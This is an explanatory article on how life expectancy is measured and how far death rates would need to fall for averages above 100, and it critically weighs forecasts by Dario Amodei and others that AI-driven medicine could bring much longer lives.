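# Will AI make life expectancy above 100 common? Forecasts, mechanisms and evidence

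## How life expectancy is measured and how it rose

Life expectancy is the average number of years that a group of people would live if they faced a given set of death rates at each age. It is a little over 73 years worldwide and about 86 in Hong Kong, one of the places where people live longest. Some AI company leaders and futurists predict that AI-driven medicine will add decades to these averages, perhaps within ten years. Many demographers, who study births, deaths and populations, think the average cannot reach 100 this century unless doctors find a way to slow ageing itself.

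Life expectancy is easy to confuse with maximum lifespan and healthspan. Maximum lifespan is the greatest age anyone has reached, so far 122 years. Healthspan is the number of years a person spends in good health. The three can change separately. For example, a cure for childhood malaria would raise life expectancy substantially in some countries without changing maximum lifespan.

### What the average measures

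Life expectancy is calculated from a life table. *United States Life Tables, 2024* (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026) starts with 100,000 imaginary newborns and applies to them, at each age, the chance of dying that Americans of that age faced in 2024. Of these newborns, 553 die before their first birthday, 58,997 are still alive at 80, 25,811 at 90 and 2,116 at 100. Together the 100,000 live 7,897,103 years, an average of 79.0 each, which is the US life expectancy for 2024.

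Demographers distinguish between period and cohort life expectancy because death rates change over time. Period life expectancy is the average age at death of an imaginary group that lived its whole life under one calendar year's death rates. Cohort life expectancy is the average age at death of the people actually born in a given year. A girl born in 2024, for example, will face the death rates of 2104 when she turns 80.

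Period and cohort life expectancy can differ by years, as a made-up country shows. Suppose people there die only at 60 or 90. In 2000, half of those who turn 60 die and the other half live to 90, so period life expectancy is 75. But babies born in 2000 don't turn 60 until 2060. If only one in five dies at 60 by then, their average lifespan, or cohort life expectancy, will be 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 90 = 84 years. Both figures are correct, and they differ by nine years because the death rate at 60 fell in between.

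Now suppose an epidemic in 2001 kills four in five of that year's 60-year-olds. Period life expectancy drops to 66 for 2001, then returns to 75 the next year, but babies born in 2001 live just as long as they would have without the epidemic. Something similar happened in real populations. In *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025) point out that the mortality crises of the early twentieth century temporarily lowered period life expectancy without slowing the gains from one birth cohort to the next.

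The cohort measure is closer to what most people think life expectancy means, but demographers can finish calculating it only when nearly everyone in the cohort has died. For younger cohorts, they have to forecast the missing death rates. Andrade and colleagues, who group all ages from 85 up, have 1938 as their most recent fully observed cohort. Official statistics are nearly always period figures, and news reports tend to blur the difference. *Life Expectancy in Japan Rises for the First Time in Three Years*, a nippon.com article, defines the average as the number of years a newborn "is expected to live", which would be true only if death rates stopped changing.

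### Three things "above 100" could mean

A prediction that lives of more than 100 years will become common could mean that a country's period life expectancy or the average age at death of a birth cohort will exceed 100, or that a certain share of a cohort, say half, will reach age 100. These would happen at different times.

As long as death rates keep falling, a cohort's average lifespan exceeds the period life expectancy for its year of birth. It is easier for half a cohort to reach 100 than for its average lifespan to reach 100, because early deaths lower the average much more than the median. Under 2024 American death rates, newborns would live to 79 on average, but half would still be alive at about 83.

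A forecast for people born in a given year can therefore be much higher than current period life expectancy. Sebastiani and Perls (2012), in *The Genetics of Extreme Longevity*, cite a projection by the epidemiologist Kaare Christensen and colleagues that half of the French girls born in 2010 will live to 100. In 2025, period life expectancy for Japanese women, the highest of any country, was still below 88. The projection may still be right, because it depends on the death rates French women will face in the 2090s and later.

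From here on, "life expectancy above 100" means a country's period life expectancy above 100 unless stated otherwise. This is the hardest of the three to reach and the only one that statisticians could confirm in the year it happened.

### From about 40 years to about 80

Life expectancy in today's rich countries was roughly 40 years around 1840 and is roughly 80 now. Many deaths in the first years of life pulled down the earlier average, but many adults lived into their sixties and seventies. Even in 1900, between 10% and 30% of American babies died in their first year, depending on where they lived, according to Sebastiani and Perls. In 2024, the US infant death rate was 552.5 per 100,000 births, or about one in 180 (Xu, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Mortality in the United States, 2024*).

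That mattered so much because preventing a death adds to the average the years that the person goes on to live. At 2024 American death rates, a child who reaches a first birthday has 78.4 years left on average, and a person of 85 has 6.7. Saving 1,000 infants out of every 100,000 births therefore raises life expectancy by about nine months, while saving 1,000 people at 85 raises it by about three and a half weeks.

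If one in ten American babies still died in infancy and all other death rates were the same as today, US life expectancy would be about 71.5 years instead of 79.0. But rich countries have already made nearly all the gains they can from preventing deaths among the young. Ending every remaining infant death in the United States would add only about 0.4 years. If no American died before 50 from any cause, life expectancy would rise by three years, to 82.0.

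Deaths at younger ages still have a larger effect on yearly changes in life expectancy. Between 2023 and 2024, the age-adjusted American death rate from accidents, a category that includes most drug overdoses, fell by 9.0 per 100,000 people, twice as much as the rate from heart disease, which fell by 4.5. Yet Arias and colleagues attribute 45.3% of the positive contributions to life expectancy that year to accidents and 9.0% to heart disease. Accidents contributed five times as much because their victims are on average much younger.

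Sebastiani and Perls credit the fall in child deaths at the start of the twentieth century to cleaner water, plumbing, pasteurised milk, vaccines, rising living standards and longer schooling. Sulfa drugs, penicillin, more vaccines and safe blood transfusion followed in the 1930s and 1940s and helped adults as well as infants. Much of the early rise in life expectancy therefore came before doctors had drugs that could cure a serious infection.

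Andrade and colleagues measured how the sources of the gains then shifted in Switzerland, which often has the highest cohort life expectancy in their estimates. For people born between 1900 and 1938, each birth year lived on average 0.52 years longer than the one before. Of that gain, 0.24 years came from falling death rates under the age of five and 0.11 from falling rates above 60. For the cohorts of 1939 to 2000, whose later lives the researchers had to forecast, the gain per birth year is 0.20 years, with 0.07 from the under-fives and 0.09 from the over-60s. Old age accounts for a larger share of the later gain because the contribution of childhood shrank, while its own contribution hardly changed.

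Heart disease was the main obstacle to longer life in this later phase, and for a long time it held men back more than women. American women outlived men by 2.0 years in 1900 and by 7.8 years in 1975. Arias and colleagues attribute the widening to heart disease and lung cancer among men who had taken up cigarettes early and in large numbers. The gap has since narrowed to 4.9 years.

*Indirect effects of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Polizzi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that falling deaths from heart and circulatory disease were among the largest sources of women's gains in life expectancy across 24 countries between 2015 and 2019. These declines added half a month of life expectancy per year in the United States and three months per year in Lithuania, nearly all of it from fewer deaths above age 60. Falling cancer deaths, mostly above age 50, also contributed. *Living Longer at Age 80* (Chamie,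 2026) reports that life expectancy at 80 is still rising worldwide.

Countries that started late went through the same change much faster. Japanese women's life expectancy rose from 53.96 years in 1947 to 87.14 in 2023, a gain of more than five months a year. South Korea added 16 years between 1970 and 2005. Daily Sabah's *Global life expectancy returns to pre-Covid levels, new research shows* reports that both sexes have gained more than 20 years worldwide since 1950, based on the Global Burden of Disease study, a long-running international project on mortality. The highest national life expectancy has risen in a nearly straight line for much of this history, a pattern that demographers interpret in opposite ways. Since about 2010, progress has slowed in many rich countries.

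### Where life expectancy stands now

COVID-19 caused a sharp fall in period life expectancy, but most of the world has now made up the loss. The World Health Organization puts the global figure at 73.3 years for 2023, against 73.4 in 2019, according to Global Issues' *Global life expectancy bounces back to near pre-pandemic levels, WHO says* (2026). It fell as low as 71.5 in 2021 (The New Indian Express, *Global life expectancy nearly back to pre-Covid levels, but healthy years lag*, 2026). Healthy life expectancy, the WHO's statistical counterpart to healthspan, was 62.8 years in 2023, still 0.4 below its 2019 level. The gap between the two 2023 figures means the average person can expect about ten years of poor health.

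The world average combines countries at very different stages of the history above. *All countries*, a table of United Nations figures from the French demographic institute INED, gives life expectancy as 64.4 years in Africa and 79.6 in Europe. Infant mortality is 41.9 per 1,000 births in Africa and 3.2 in Europe. Preventing child deaths can still raise life expectancy in Africa by years, and so raise the world average.

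The newest figures for the longest-lived places are for 2025. The Star's *Women top last year’s global life expectancy rankings* (2026) gives those for Japan, and Macau Post Daily's *Macau’s life expectancy reaches 83.5 years in 2025* gives those for Hong Kong. The Star's *Why has Hong Kong women’s life expectancy hit record high?* (2025) covers the city's pandemic low.

| Place | Year | Women | Men | Pandemic low (women / men) |
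|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 2025 | 88.7 | 83.3 | 86.8 / 80.7 in 2022 |
| Japan | 2025 | 87.33 | 81.35 | 87.09 / 81.05 in 2022 |
| United States | 2024 | 81.4 | 76.5 | 79.3 / 74.0 in 2021 |

Japanese women have had the highest life expectancy of any country for 41 years in a row, in a ranking that excludes Hong Kong, a Chinese territory. Japanese men rank seventh, behind men in Sweden (82.52 years) and five other countries. Life expectancy in Hong Kong has risen well above its pandemic low. Japan's recovery looks slower. Polizzi and colleagues, whose calculation differs slightly from the health ministry's, put Japanese women's life expectancy at 87.9 years in 2020, before the country's main losses to the virus.

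The United States had the largest fall of the three. American men lost 2.1 years of life expectancy in 2020 alone, the largest drop that year for either sex in the 24 countries Polizzi and colleagues studied. Arias and colleagues report that by 2024 life expectancy had returned to or passed its 2019 level for Asian, Black and White Americans, but not for Hispanic or Native Americans.

The rebound continued in 2025. Tsai (2026), in *Provisional Data*, gives a death rate of 689.2 per 100,000 for that year, 4.6% lower than in 2024 and the lowest on record. The government had not yet calculated life expectancy from those provisional deaths, but demographers consulted by the Colorado broadcaster KRDO expected it to reach a record high. Such a jump comes mostly from recovery after the pandemic and a fall in overdoses. Neither can be repeated many times, so it would be a mistake to project the recent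 American pace into the future.

### The chance of reaching 100

At 2024 death rates, 2.1% of Americans would reach 100 (3.0% of women and 1.2% of men). Among Asian Americans, the longest-lived group in the US tables, the share would be 6.9%. Those who reached 100 would live another 2.2 years on average.

That short remaining time is one reason why centenarians are a much smaller share of the living than of any birth cohort. Sebastiani and Perls estimated one centenarian per 10,000 people in the United States and other developed countries in 1994, and one per 5,000 by 2012. Even a population that had always lived under 2024 American death rates, with a steady number of births, would have only about one per 1,700. Today's centenarians also come from generations that faced higher death rates. Of Americans born between 1896 and 1905, about 1% of women and 0.1% of men lived past 100. The doubling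 between 1994 and 2012 owes a good deal to improvements in infant survival in the early twentieth century.

The 2.1% is a period figure, so it makes no allowance for future progress. Cohort projections, which do, are far higher. Sebastiani and Perls reproduce British government estimates that give a woman born in 1931 a 5.1% chance of reaching 100, a woman born in 1961 a 16.2% chance, and a woman born in 1991 a 26.4% chance. For men the chances are 2.5%, 10.5% and 19.2%. Most of the gap between 2% and 26% depends on improvements in survival that have not happened yet, at ages women born in 1991 will not reach until the 2070s or later. Such projections also assume that a quarter or a half of the population could live to 100 in good enough conditions. Sebastiani and Perls, who have spent their careers studying centenarians, wrote that this "really is not known".

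## How far death rates would have to fall for an average of 100

A formula from 1825 gives a good idea of how far death rates would have to fall for life expectancy to reach 100. Benjamin Gompertz, a London actuary who wanted to price annuities more reliably, noticed that the death rate of adults grows by a roughly constant percentage with each year of age. In modern notation, his law is

μ(x) = α · e^(βx)

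where μ(x) is the death rate at age x, α is the level at which the curve starts and β is the speed at which it climbs. From here on, "rate of ageing" means β. The law covers only adults, so α is a starting point for the curve and not the death rate of real newborns, which is far higher.

Death rates double with every 0.693/β years of age. *Deciphering death* (Kirkwood, 2015) describes the work of the biophysicist George Sacher, who put the doubling time at 3,100 days, or eight and a half years, for white American women in 1969 and at 220 days for house mice.

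### A worked example

Suppose β is 0.1 and the most common age at death is 90. The number of deaths at each age is the number of survivors times the death rate. As people get older, the death rate grows by about 10% a year while the number of survivors falls at the death rate, so deaths peak when the death rate reaches 10% a year. For that to happen at 90, α must be 0.0000123.

The share of people still alive at age x is e^(−(α/β)(e^(βx) − 1)), which gives 6.6% at 100. Adding up the shares alive at every age gives a life expectancy of 84.2 years, close to the midpoint of the 2025 figures for Japanese women and men. The example leaves out infant deaths and accidents, which have little effect on the average in such a long-lived population.

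Medicine could raise this average to 100 in two basic ways. It could lower death rates by the same percentage at every age, or it could make them rise more slowly with age.

| | Example population | Death rates 79% lower at every age | Rate of ageing 27% lower from age 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 84.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Death rate per year at 60 | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.22% |
| Death rate per year at 80 | 3.7% | 0.76% | 0.96% |
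| Death rate per year at 100 | 27% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Share reaching 100 | 6.6% | 57% | 57% |
| Share passing 122 | about 1 in 45 billion | 0.6% | 6% |

Cutting death rates by the same percentage at every age shifts the whole curve to later ages without changing β. A 79% cut shifts it by 15.8 years, so an 80-year-old would face the death rate that a 64-year-old faces now. The number of years gained is −ln(1 − cut)/β, where ln is the natural logarithm. Gaining one year requires a 9.5% cut, and each further year requires cutting the remaining death rate by another 9.5%.

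Slower ageing, by contrast, reduces death rates more at older ages. With β at 0.073 instead of 0.1, death rates double every nine and a half years instead of every seven. They are 55% lower at 60, 74% lower at 80 and 85% lower at 100. Both changes give the same average and the same share of centenarians, but with slower ageing, ten times as many people live past 122, the current record.

The slowdown needed to reach 100 depends heavily on the age at which it starts. The same 27% slowdown starting at 60 would raise life expectancy only to about 90. With that starting age, the rate of ageing would have to fall by 54% to reach 100.

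The shares of people passing 122 are much less certain than the averages, because they depend on whether the Gompertz law holds at extreme ages. *Regularities in human mortality after age 105* reports no rapid rise in the risk of death after 105 in any of the populations it covers, but *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* argues that faulty records make late death rates look too low. If death rates stopped rising at 105, the 79% cut would produce an average of nearly 102, and about 8% of people would pass 122 instead of 0.6%.

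### Which of the two has happened so far

Almost all past progress has come from lower death rates, not from slower ageing in the Gompertz sense (a slower rise in death rates with age). Kirkwood describes a comparison of India and the United States in 1900, Mexico in 1940 and Sweden in 1949. Death rates differed greatly among them, but after the age of 40 they doubled about every eight years in all four. Australian prisoners in Japanese camps in 1945 died at a much higher rate than civilians in Australia at every age, but their death rate rose with age at the same speed. The demographer James Vaupel argued that this rate of increase, β, is the same for all human populations, past and present.

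There is some evidence that progress so far has cut death rates a lot at 50, less at 80 and hardly at all in the late nineties. *The Compensation Effect of Mortality* (Gavrilova and Gavrilov, 2025) analysed United Nations life tables for 251 countries and regions from 1980 to 2020. It found that death rates tend to rise more steeply with age in populations where they are lower in early adulthood, so the rates of different populations converge at an advanced age. In industrialised countries that age is about 96, much the same as in estimates from more than thirty years ago.

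If every future improvement in the example pivoted around 96 in this way, life expectancy could never exceed about 97, even if almost nobody died before 90. For an average of 100, death rates in the late nineties would have to fall as well.

Some researchers have argued that the convergence is a statistical artefact, because anyone who overestimates the slope of a Gompertz curve when fitting it will also underestimate its starting level. Gavrilova and Gavrilov reply that the convergence is visible in the raw death rates, without any fitting. Their own data include an exception, however, so the convergence looks like a strong tendency rather than a fixed law. Japanese women have low death rates in early adulthood that rise unusually slowly with age, which leaves them with exceptionally low death rates in old age.

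### Why curing one disease adds so little

Curing heart disease or cancer would bring average life expectancy only a little closer to 100, because most of the people saved would be old and would soon die of other diseases.

*United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013), an official report, recalculates life expectancy as if each of 33 causes of death, one at a time, no longer existed. Americans had a 31% chance of eventually dying of heart disease and a 22% chance of dying of cancer. Eliminating heart disease would have added almost 4 years to life expectancy, and eliminating cancer a little over 3. Eliminating any of the other leading causes, such as diabetes, would have added much less.

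Other estimates are similar. *The price of curing cancer* puts the gain in German life expectancy at 3.25 years. *The Rationale for Delaying Aging and the Prevention of Age-Related Diseases* gives 2.87 years for all cardiovascular disease. *The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished*, by the demographer S. Jay Olshansky, gives about 3 years for cancer and 4.5 for heart disease.

The Gompertz formula gives nearly the same answer. If heart disease causes 31% of deaths at every age, removing it cuts death rates by 31% and adds 3.7 years to life expectancy. For cancer, the formula gives 2.5 years, somewhat less than the official figure, probably because cancer tends to kill at younger ages than heart disease.

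Removing both diseases cuts death rates in the example by 53% and adds 7.6 years, more than the 6.2 years from adding their separate gains, because fewer of the people saved from one disease go on to die of the other. Scott, Ellison and Sinclair (2021), in *The economic value of targeting aging*, use this point, which economists call competing risks, to argue for treatments that act on many diseases at once. But even the two biggest cures together would raise life expectancy in the example only to about 92. Reaching 100 would mean eliminating causes responsible for four in five deaths.

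Olshansky and colleagues calculated around 1990 that curing all fatal diseases would raise life expectancy to about 90. Death rates have fallen since, so the same cures would probably raise it somewhat higher in a long-lived country today.

All these calculations assume that a cured patient is as healthy as anyone else of the same age, which is often untrue. *The rise in the number of long-term survivors from different diseases* finds that patients in Sweden survived longer after all five conditions it examined over two decades. Longer survival after heart attacks and strokes raised the country's life expectancy. For breast and colon cancer, the net effect was slightly negative, because the growing number of long-term survivors had higher death rates in old age than the rest of the population. Cause-elimination figures are therefore better read as upper estimates of what treating a single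 disease would achieve.

### What Olshansky's 2024 figures imply

In 2024, Olshansky and colleagues argued in *Nature Aging* that radical life extension is implausible this century, partly because of how far death rates would have to fall to add one year to life expectancy. Raising men's life expectancy from 82 to 83 would require death rates to fall by 9.5% at every age, and raising women's from 88 to 89 would require a 20.3% fall, according to Healio's *Advances in life expectancy have slowed* (2024). The physician Peter Attia identifies these as figures for Japan.

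The men's figure is exactly what the Gompertz formula gives for one extra year when β is 0.1. The women's figure is hard to explain, because in the example a 20.3% cut adds 2.3 years, not one. Attia attributes the difference to women's longer lives, saying that each further year is harder to gain.

Attia's explanation is right about the direction of the effect. Demographers measure the effect with life table entropy, the percentage by which life expectancy rises when death rates fall by 1% at every age. *Cross-sectional Average Length of Life Entropy* (Su and Canudas-Romo, 2024) describes the measure. It is 0 if everyone dies at the same age and 1 if the death rate is the same at all ages. In the example it is 0.12, so a 1% cut in death rates adds about five weeks. Women's deaths are concentrated in a somewhat narrower range of ages than men's, so their entropy is lower and each extra year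 of life expectancy requires a larger fall in death rates.

The effect is far too small to double the cut in death rates needed for each extra year, though. For a 20.3% cut to add only one year, women's death rates would have to double about every three years of age, but in real populations they double closer to every eight. The 20.3% figure must therefore reflect something other than an equal cut at every age. A cut of about 10% per extra year is a safer guide for both sexes.

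Raising life expectancy to 100 would still be hard. If each added year required a 10% cut in death rates, Japanese women would need rates about 70% lower than today's, and men about 85% lower. Ending all deaths before 50 would add only 1 to 1.5 years to their life expectancy, according to Attia.

The paper also considers a life expectancy of 110 for Japanese women, which they would reach after 75 years if it rose by 0.3 years per year. *Have We Maxed Out on Life Expectancy Gains?* quotes the paper's conclusion that this "would require the complete cure or elimination of most major causes of death". In the worked example, an average of 110 requires a 92% cut in death rates at every age, or a 38% lower rate of ageing from age 30.

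Olshansky and colleagues add that 70% of the women would then reach 100 and 6% would reach 150. The slowdown in the example gives a similar share at 100 (74%) but only about 0.1% at 150. The 6% therefore depends heavily on how the paper extends death rates to ages nobody has reached, so it is much weaker evidence against an average of 110 than the size of the cut in death rates.

### If death rates stopped rising with age

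As ageing slows, life expectancy rises modestly at first, then very steeply as ageing nears a complete stop. In the example, halving the rate of ageing from age 30 gives a life expectancy of about 125. Cutting it by three quarters gives about 193. Stopping it entirely gives about 4,000, because everyone would permanently keep a 30-year-old's death rate of 0.025% a year.

If the death rate is the same at every age, life expectancy is one divided by that rate. Similarly, a die has a one in six chance of landing on six, so it takes six rolls on average to get one. If one person in 1,000 died each year at every age, people would live 1,000 years on average.

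The figure of 4,000 is too high for real people because the example excludes accidents. Gompertz suggested that death might have two causes, chance and a growing inability to withstand destruction, and later actuaries added a constant to his formula to represent chance. When ageing adds little to the death rate, that constant determines how long people live.

Healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries have a 0.05% to 0.08% chance of dying each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) takes a rate of 0.07% and assumes that rejuvenation medicine developed by superintelligent AI could hold everyone at that level. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007).

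The average depends heavily on the assumed annual death rate. It would be 2,000 years at 0.05% and 1,250 at 0.08%. Lifespans would also vary widely. At 0.07%, about 7% of people would die before 100 and half before 990, while some would live for many thousands of years. Entropy in such a population is 1, so halving the risk of accidents would double life expectancy, whereas halving all death rates in the worked example adds only seven years.

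Bostrom's assumption requires far lower death rates than an average of 100 does. Compared with the worked example, the death rate would have to be 98% lower at age 80 and 99.7% lower at age 100, and stay that low for centuries.

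## The case that AI will bring very long lives soon

For life expectancy to reach 100, death rates would have to fall by about 70% among Japanese women and 85% among Japanese men. If they fell by 2% a year, that would take about 60 years for women and more than 90 for men. Some people who build AI think it could cut this to about ten years, and a few expect it to bring ageing itself under control.

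Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) gives the most detailed version of this forecast. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and previously worked in biology and neuroscience. He presents the essay as educated guesswork about what could happen if everything goes right, and warns that all of it "could very easily be wrong".

### Fitting a century of biology into a decade

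Amodei's forecast covers the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He defines powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, uses a computer as a person would and can work alone for weeks. It would run as millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026, or much later.

Amodei envisions AI as a virtual biologist rather than a tool for analysing data. It would design experiments, direct lab robots or human technicians to run them, and invent new ways of measuring things. This is his reply to the many biologists who doubt that AI can transform their field because even good analysis cannot make up for poor data.

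Amodei then argues that more than half of all progress in biology comes from major discoveries made about once a year. Most of these are new tools, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, or CAR-T therapy, which reprograms a patient's immune cells to attack cancer. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at ten times the present rate or faster. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many of the discoveries could also have been made earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that it could be used for general gene editing.

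These are good reasons to think that talent matters in biology, but they come from looking back at successes. Almost any discovery seems overdue in hindsight, and the list leaves out researchers who spent those years on equally clever ideas that failed.

Amodei expects AI to bring 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He is "very skeptical" that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because experiments take time and often have to follow one another. If a treatment needs five experiments in sequence, each lasting a year, it will take five years whether ten scientists work on it or ten million. Ten million scientists could still speed up progress overall by running hundreds of such projects at once.

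Clinical trials are the obvious obstacle, and Amodei blames much of their slowness on weak drugs. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months, so researchers need very large trials to measure its benefit. Regulators can approve a drug much faster when it works very well. They approved COVID vaccines in nine months, and he thinks two months would have been enough. If each drug took about a year and companies tested many at once, they could still fit a few rounds of trial and error into the decade.

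Vaccines suit this argument better than most medicines. During a pandemic, a trial can show within months whether a vaccine reduces cases, whereas a trial of a drug against ageing might take decades to show whether people live longer. Amodei accepts this. He thinks the most important thing still missing may be a reliable biological marker of ageing, one that improves only if ageing really slows. He also points out that AI might double the human lifespan within 5 to 10 years, but that nobody would be able to tell by then.

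### Whether a second doubling is "on trend"

Amodei expects this compressed century to eliminate most cancer, prevent Alzheimer's disease and nearly all infectious disease, and double the human lifespan to 150. He calls the doubling "on trend" because life expectancy almost doubled in the twentieth century, from about 40 to about 75.

At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explained his reasoning more explicitly, as reported in PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. He argued that if a century of biology fits into 5 to 10 years, and lifespans would otherwise have taken 100 years to double, then a doubling in 5 to 10 years is "not at all crazy". The logic is sound, but it depends on the assumption that lifespans would have doubled in a century without AI.

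Life expectancy first doubled largely because fewer children died, and rich countries cannot repeat that gain because few children there now die. If no American died before 50, life expectancy would still be only 82. Raising it to 150 would require another 68 years, all from people over 50 living longer.

Amodei acknowledges that the earlier gains mostly came from preventing childhood deaths and that slowing ageing will take different methods. In a footnote he says he is still willing to trust the trend, because any smooth trend in something complex is the sum of very different components. This is reasonable, and history partly supports it, since falling deaths from heart disease became a main source of progress after child deaths had become rare.

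But the gains shrank when their source changed. In Switzerland, life expectancy rises less than half as much from one birth year to the next for people born after 1938 as for those born before, though these figures are partly forecast. The highest national life expectancy has also followed something close to a straight line, adding a similar number of years in each period rather than doubling repeatedly. By Amodei's figures, the twentieth century added 35 years. Adding another 35 to 75 would give 110, while another doubling would give 150.

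Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and concludes that humans were already on track to eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, cancer death rates would be 87% lower after 100 years, and the 95% cut he thinks possible would take nearly 150 years.

If death rates from all causes fell by 2% a year at every age, life expectancy in the previous section's worked example would rise from 84.2 to about 94 after 50 years and about 104 after 100. That rate is generous, since death rates have fallen more slowly among the very old. So if AI compressed a century of ordinary medical progress into a decade, life expectancy in the longest-lived countries might just pass 100, but 50 years of progress, the low end of Amodei's range, would not be enough.

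An average lifespan of 150 is much further away. In the same example, it would require death rates to be 99.9% lower at every age, or ageing to be 63% slower from the age of 30. With the slower ageing, death rates would double every 18 or 19 years instead of every seven. No past improvement in human survival resembles either change, so the trend does not make an average of 150 likely, and reaching it would take a new kind of medicine.

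Amodei gives two arguments that such medicine is possible. He says that existing drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25% to 50%, and that some turtles live for 200 years, so humans are clearly not at a theoretical limit. The turtles show that no law of nature rules out a very long life, but not that a drug could give one to an adult human, whose body evolved to last a different length of time. The rat results are more relevant, but their value depends on whether they carry over to people.

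Both examples also concern maximum lifespan, whereas the rise from 40 to 75 was in average lifespan. Amodei uses "lifespan" for both, so the shift is easy to miss.

### Ending disease

Amodei's statements in 2026 have been more about disease than lifespan. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he says only that a century of medical progress in a few years might greatly increase the human lifespan, and he lists this among the changes that could go wrong by happening too quickly. In September he predicted that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, according to Mion's *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026).

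Amodei went further in November, in a video for investors before Anthropic sold shares to the public. He said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, as quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer*. He has not postponed the deadline since 2024, when he suggested that all this could happen within 7 to 12 years, or between 2031 and 2036.

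Amodei was more careful later that month, after the shares had begun trading. Open Magazine's *Can AI Deliver 100 Years of Medical Progress in 10?* quotes him as saying that "at this point, all we have are early results" and that experiments and trials "will still take time", although AI could speed them up substantially. In August, in a comment that Willison (2026) reproduces, he had written that the most accurate criticism of AI companies is that they have not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world.

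Amodei predicted much the same cures two years before the company's share sale and explained his reasons at length, so the company's motive to attract investors is not enough reason to dismiss the prediction. Pharmaceutical executives doubt that AI can get around long trials and approvals, as Shrivastav reports in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*.

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has also said AI could help end disease within about a decade. Hassabis shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Amodei treats AlphaFold as a proof of principle because it far outperformed decades of careful human modelling, though only on a narrow problem.

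Ending disease would probably not raise average life expectancy to 100, unless "disease" includes ageing. By Olshansky's calculation, even curing every fatal disease would probably raise the average only into the nineties, so Hassabis and Amodei could be right about disease and the average might still not reach 100.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in November 2026 that death could become a choice, but gave no date. He expects significant strides in curing diseases within 12 to 18 months. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* also quotes Elon Musk, who argues that people must be programmed to die because all parts of the body age together (nobody has an old left arm and a young right one). He thinks the program could be changed. But bodies could also age evenly without any such program. If one organ usually failed long before the rest, evolution would favour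 people in whom it lasted longer, until most organs wore out at about the same time.

### Longevity escape velocity

Amodei suggests that a lifespan of 150 would give people time to benefit from later discoveries that could extend their lives further. This idea is called longevity escape velocity, the hypothetical point at which medicine adds at least one year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year that passes.

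A woman in the example population is 70 in 2030. At that year's death rates, she has 17.8 years left on average. Suppose medical progress adds 0.2 years to life expectancy in the first year, 0.4 in the second, 0.6 in the third and so on. In 2031 she is 71, but she faces the death rate that a 70.8-year-old faced in 2030.

| Year | Her age | Years added by medicine that year | Age with the same death rate in 2030 | Years she has left |
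|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 70 | – | 70.0 | 17.8 |
| 2031 | 71 | 0.2 | 70.8 | 17.2 |
| 2032 | 72 | 0.4 | 71.4 | 16.7 |
| 2033 | 73 | 0.6 | 71.8 | 16.4 |
| 2034 | 74 | 0.8 | 72.0 | 16.3 |
| 2035 | 75 | 1.0 | 72.0 | 16.3 |
| 2036 | 76 | 1.2 | 71.8 | 16.4 |
| 2037 | 77 | 1.4 | 71.4 | 16.7 |
| 2038 | 78 | 1.6 | 70.8 | 17.2 |
| 2039 | 79 | 1.8 | 70.0 | 17.8 |

In this scenario, medicine reaches escape velocity in 2035, when a woman's remaining life expectancy stops falling as she ages. At 79 she can expect to live as many more years as she could at 70. If medical progress had continued to add only 0.2 years of life expectancy per year, she could expect just 12.7 more years at 79.

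Escape velocity is a different milestone from a life expectancy of 100. In this example, national life expectancy is only 93 in 2039, and if the yearly gains keep growing, it passes 100 in 2043, eight years after escape velocity. A country could also reach 100 without ever coming near escape velocity, though at a gain of 0.2 years per year it would take until 2109.

People would still die after escape velocity. If medicine added exactly one year of life expectancy per year from 2030 onwards, the woman's chance of dying would stay at about 1.35% a year instead of rising, and she would live another 74 years on average. Someone aged 50 in 2030 would live about 550 more years on average. Someone aged 85 would live only 16 or 17 more, because their chance of dying would stay at 6% a year.

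Each added year of life expectancy requires a 9.5% cut in death rates. Escape velocity would require a cut that large every year from medical progress alone, leaving death rates 63% lower after ten years. Even in 2025, an exceptional year of recovery, the American death rate fell by only 4.6%.

Amodei's compressed century would raise life expectancy quickly for a while. Ordinary progress, with death rates falling 2% a year, adds about 0.2 years of life expectancy per year, so progress ten times as fast would add about two. That pace would last only as long as AI kept finding new treatments at the same rate. If AI only brought forward the discoveries of the next 100 years, life expectancy would rise to about 104 and the gains would then slow down again.

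In 2026 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil gave 2032 as the date of longevity escape velocity, later than some of his earlier dates. He has long based his forecasts on the exponential growth of computing power, and he expects medicine to improve exponentially too as biology becomes a matter of processing information. The link between the two is the weak point of his argument, because computing power has grown exponentially for decades while life expectancy has risen in a straight line at best.

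Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur and futurist, gave similar advice in 2025. According to TechSpot, he said the key is to avoid dying "from something stupid" before 2030, after which AI and other technologies will help people reach escape velocity.

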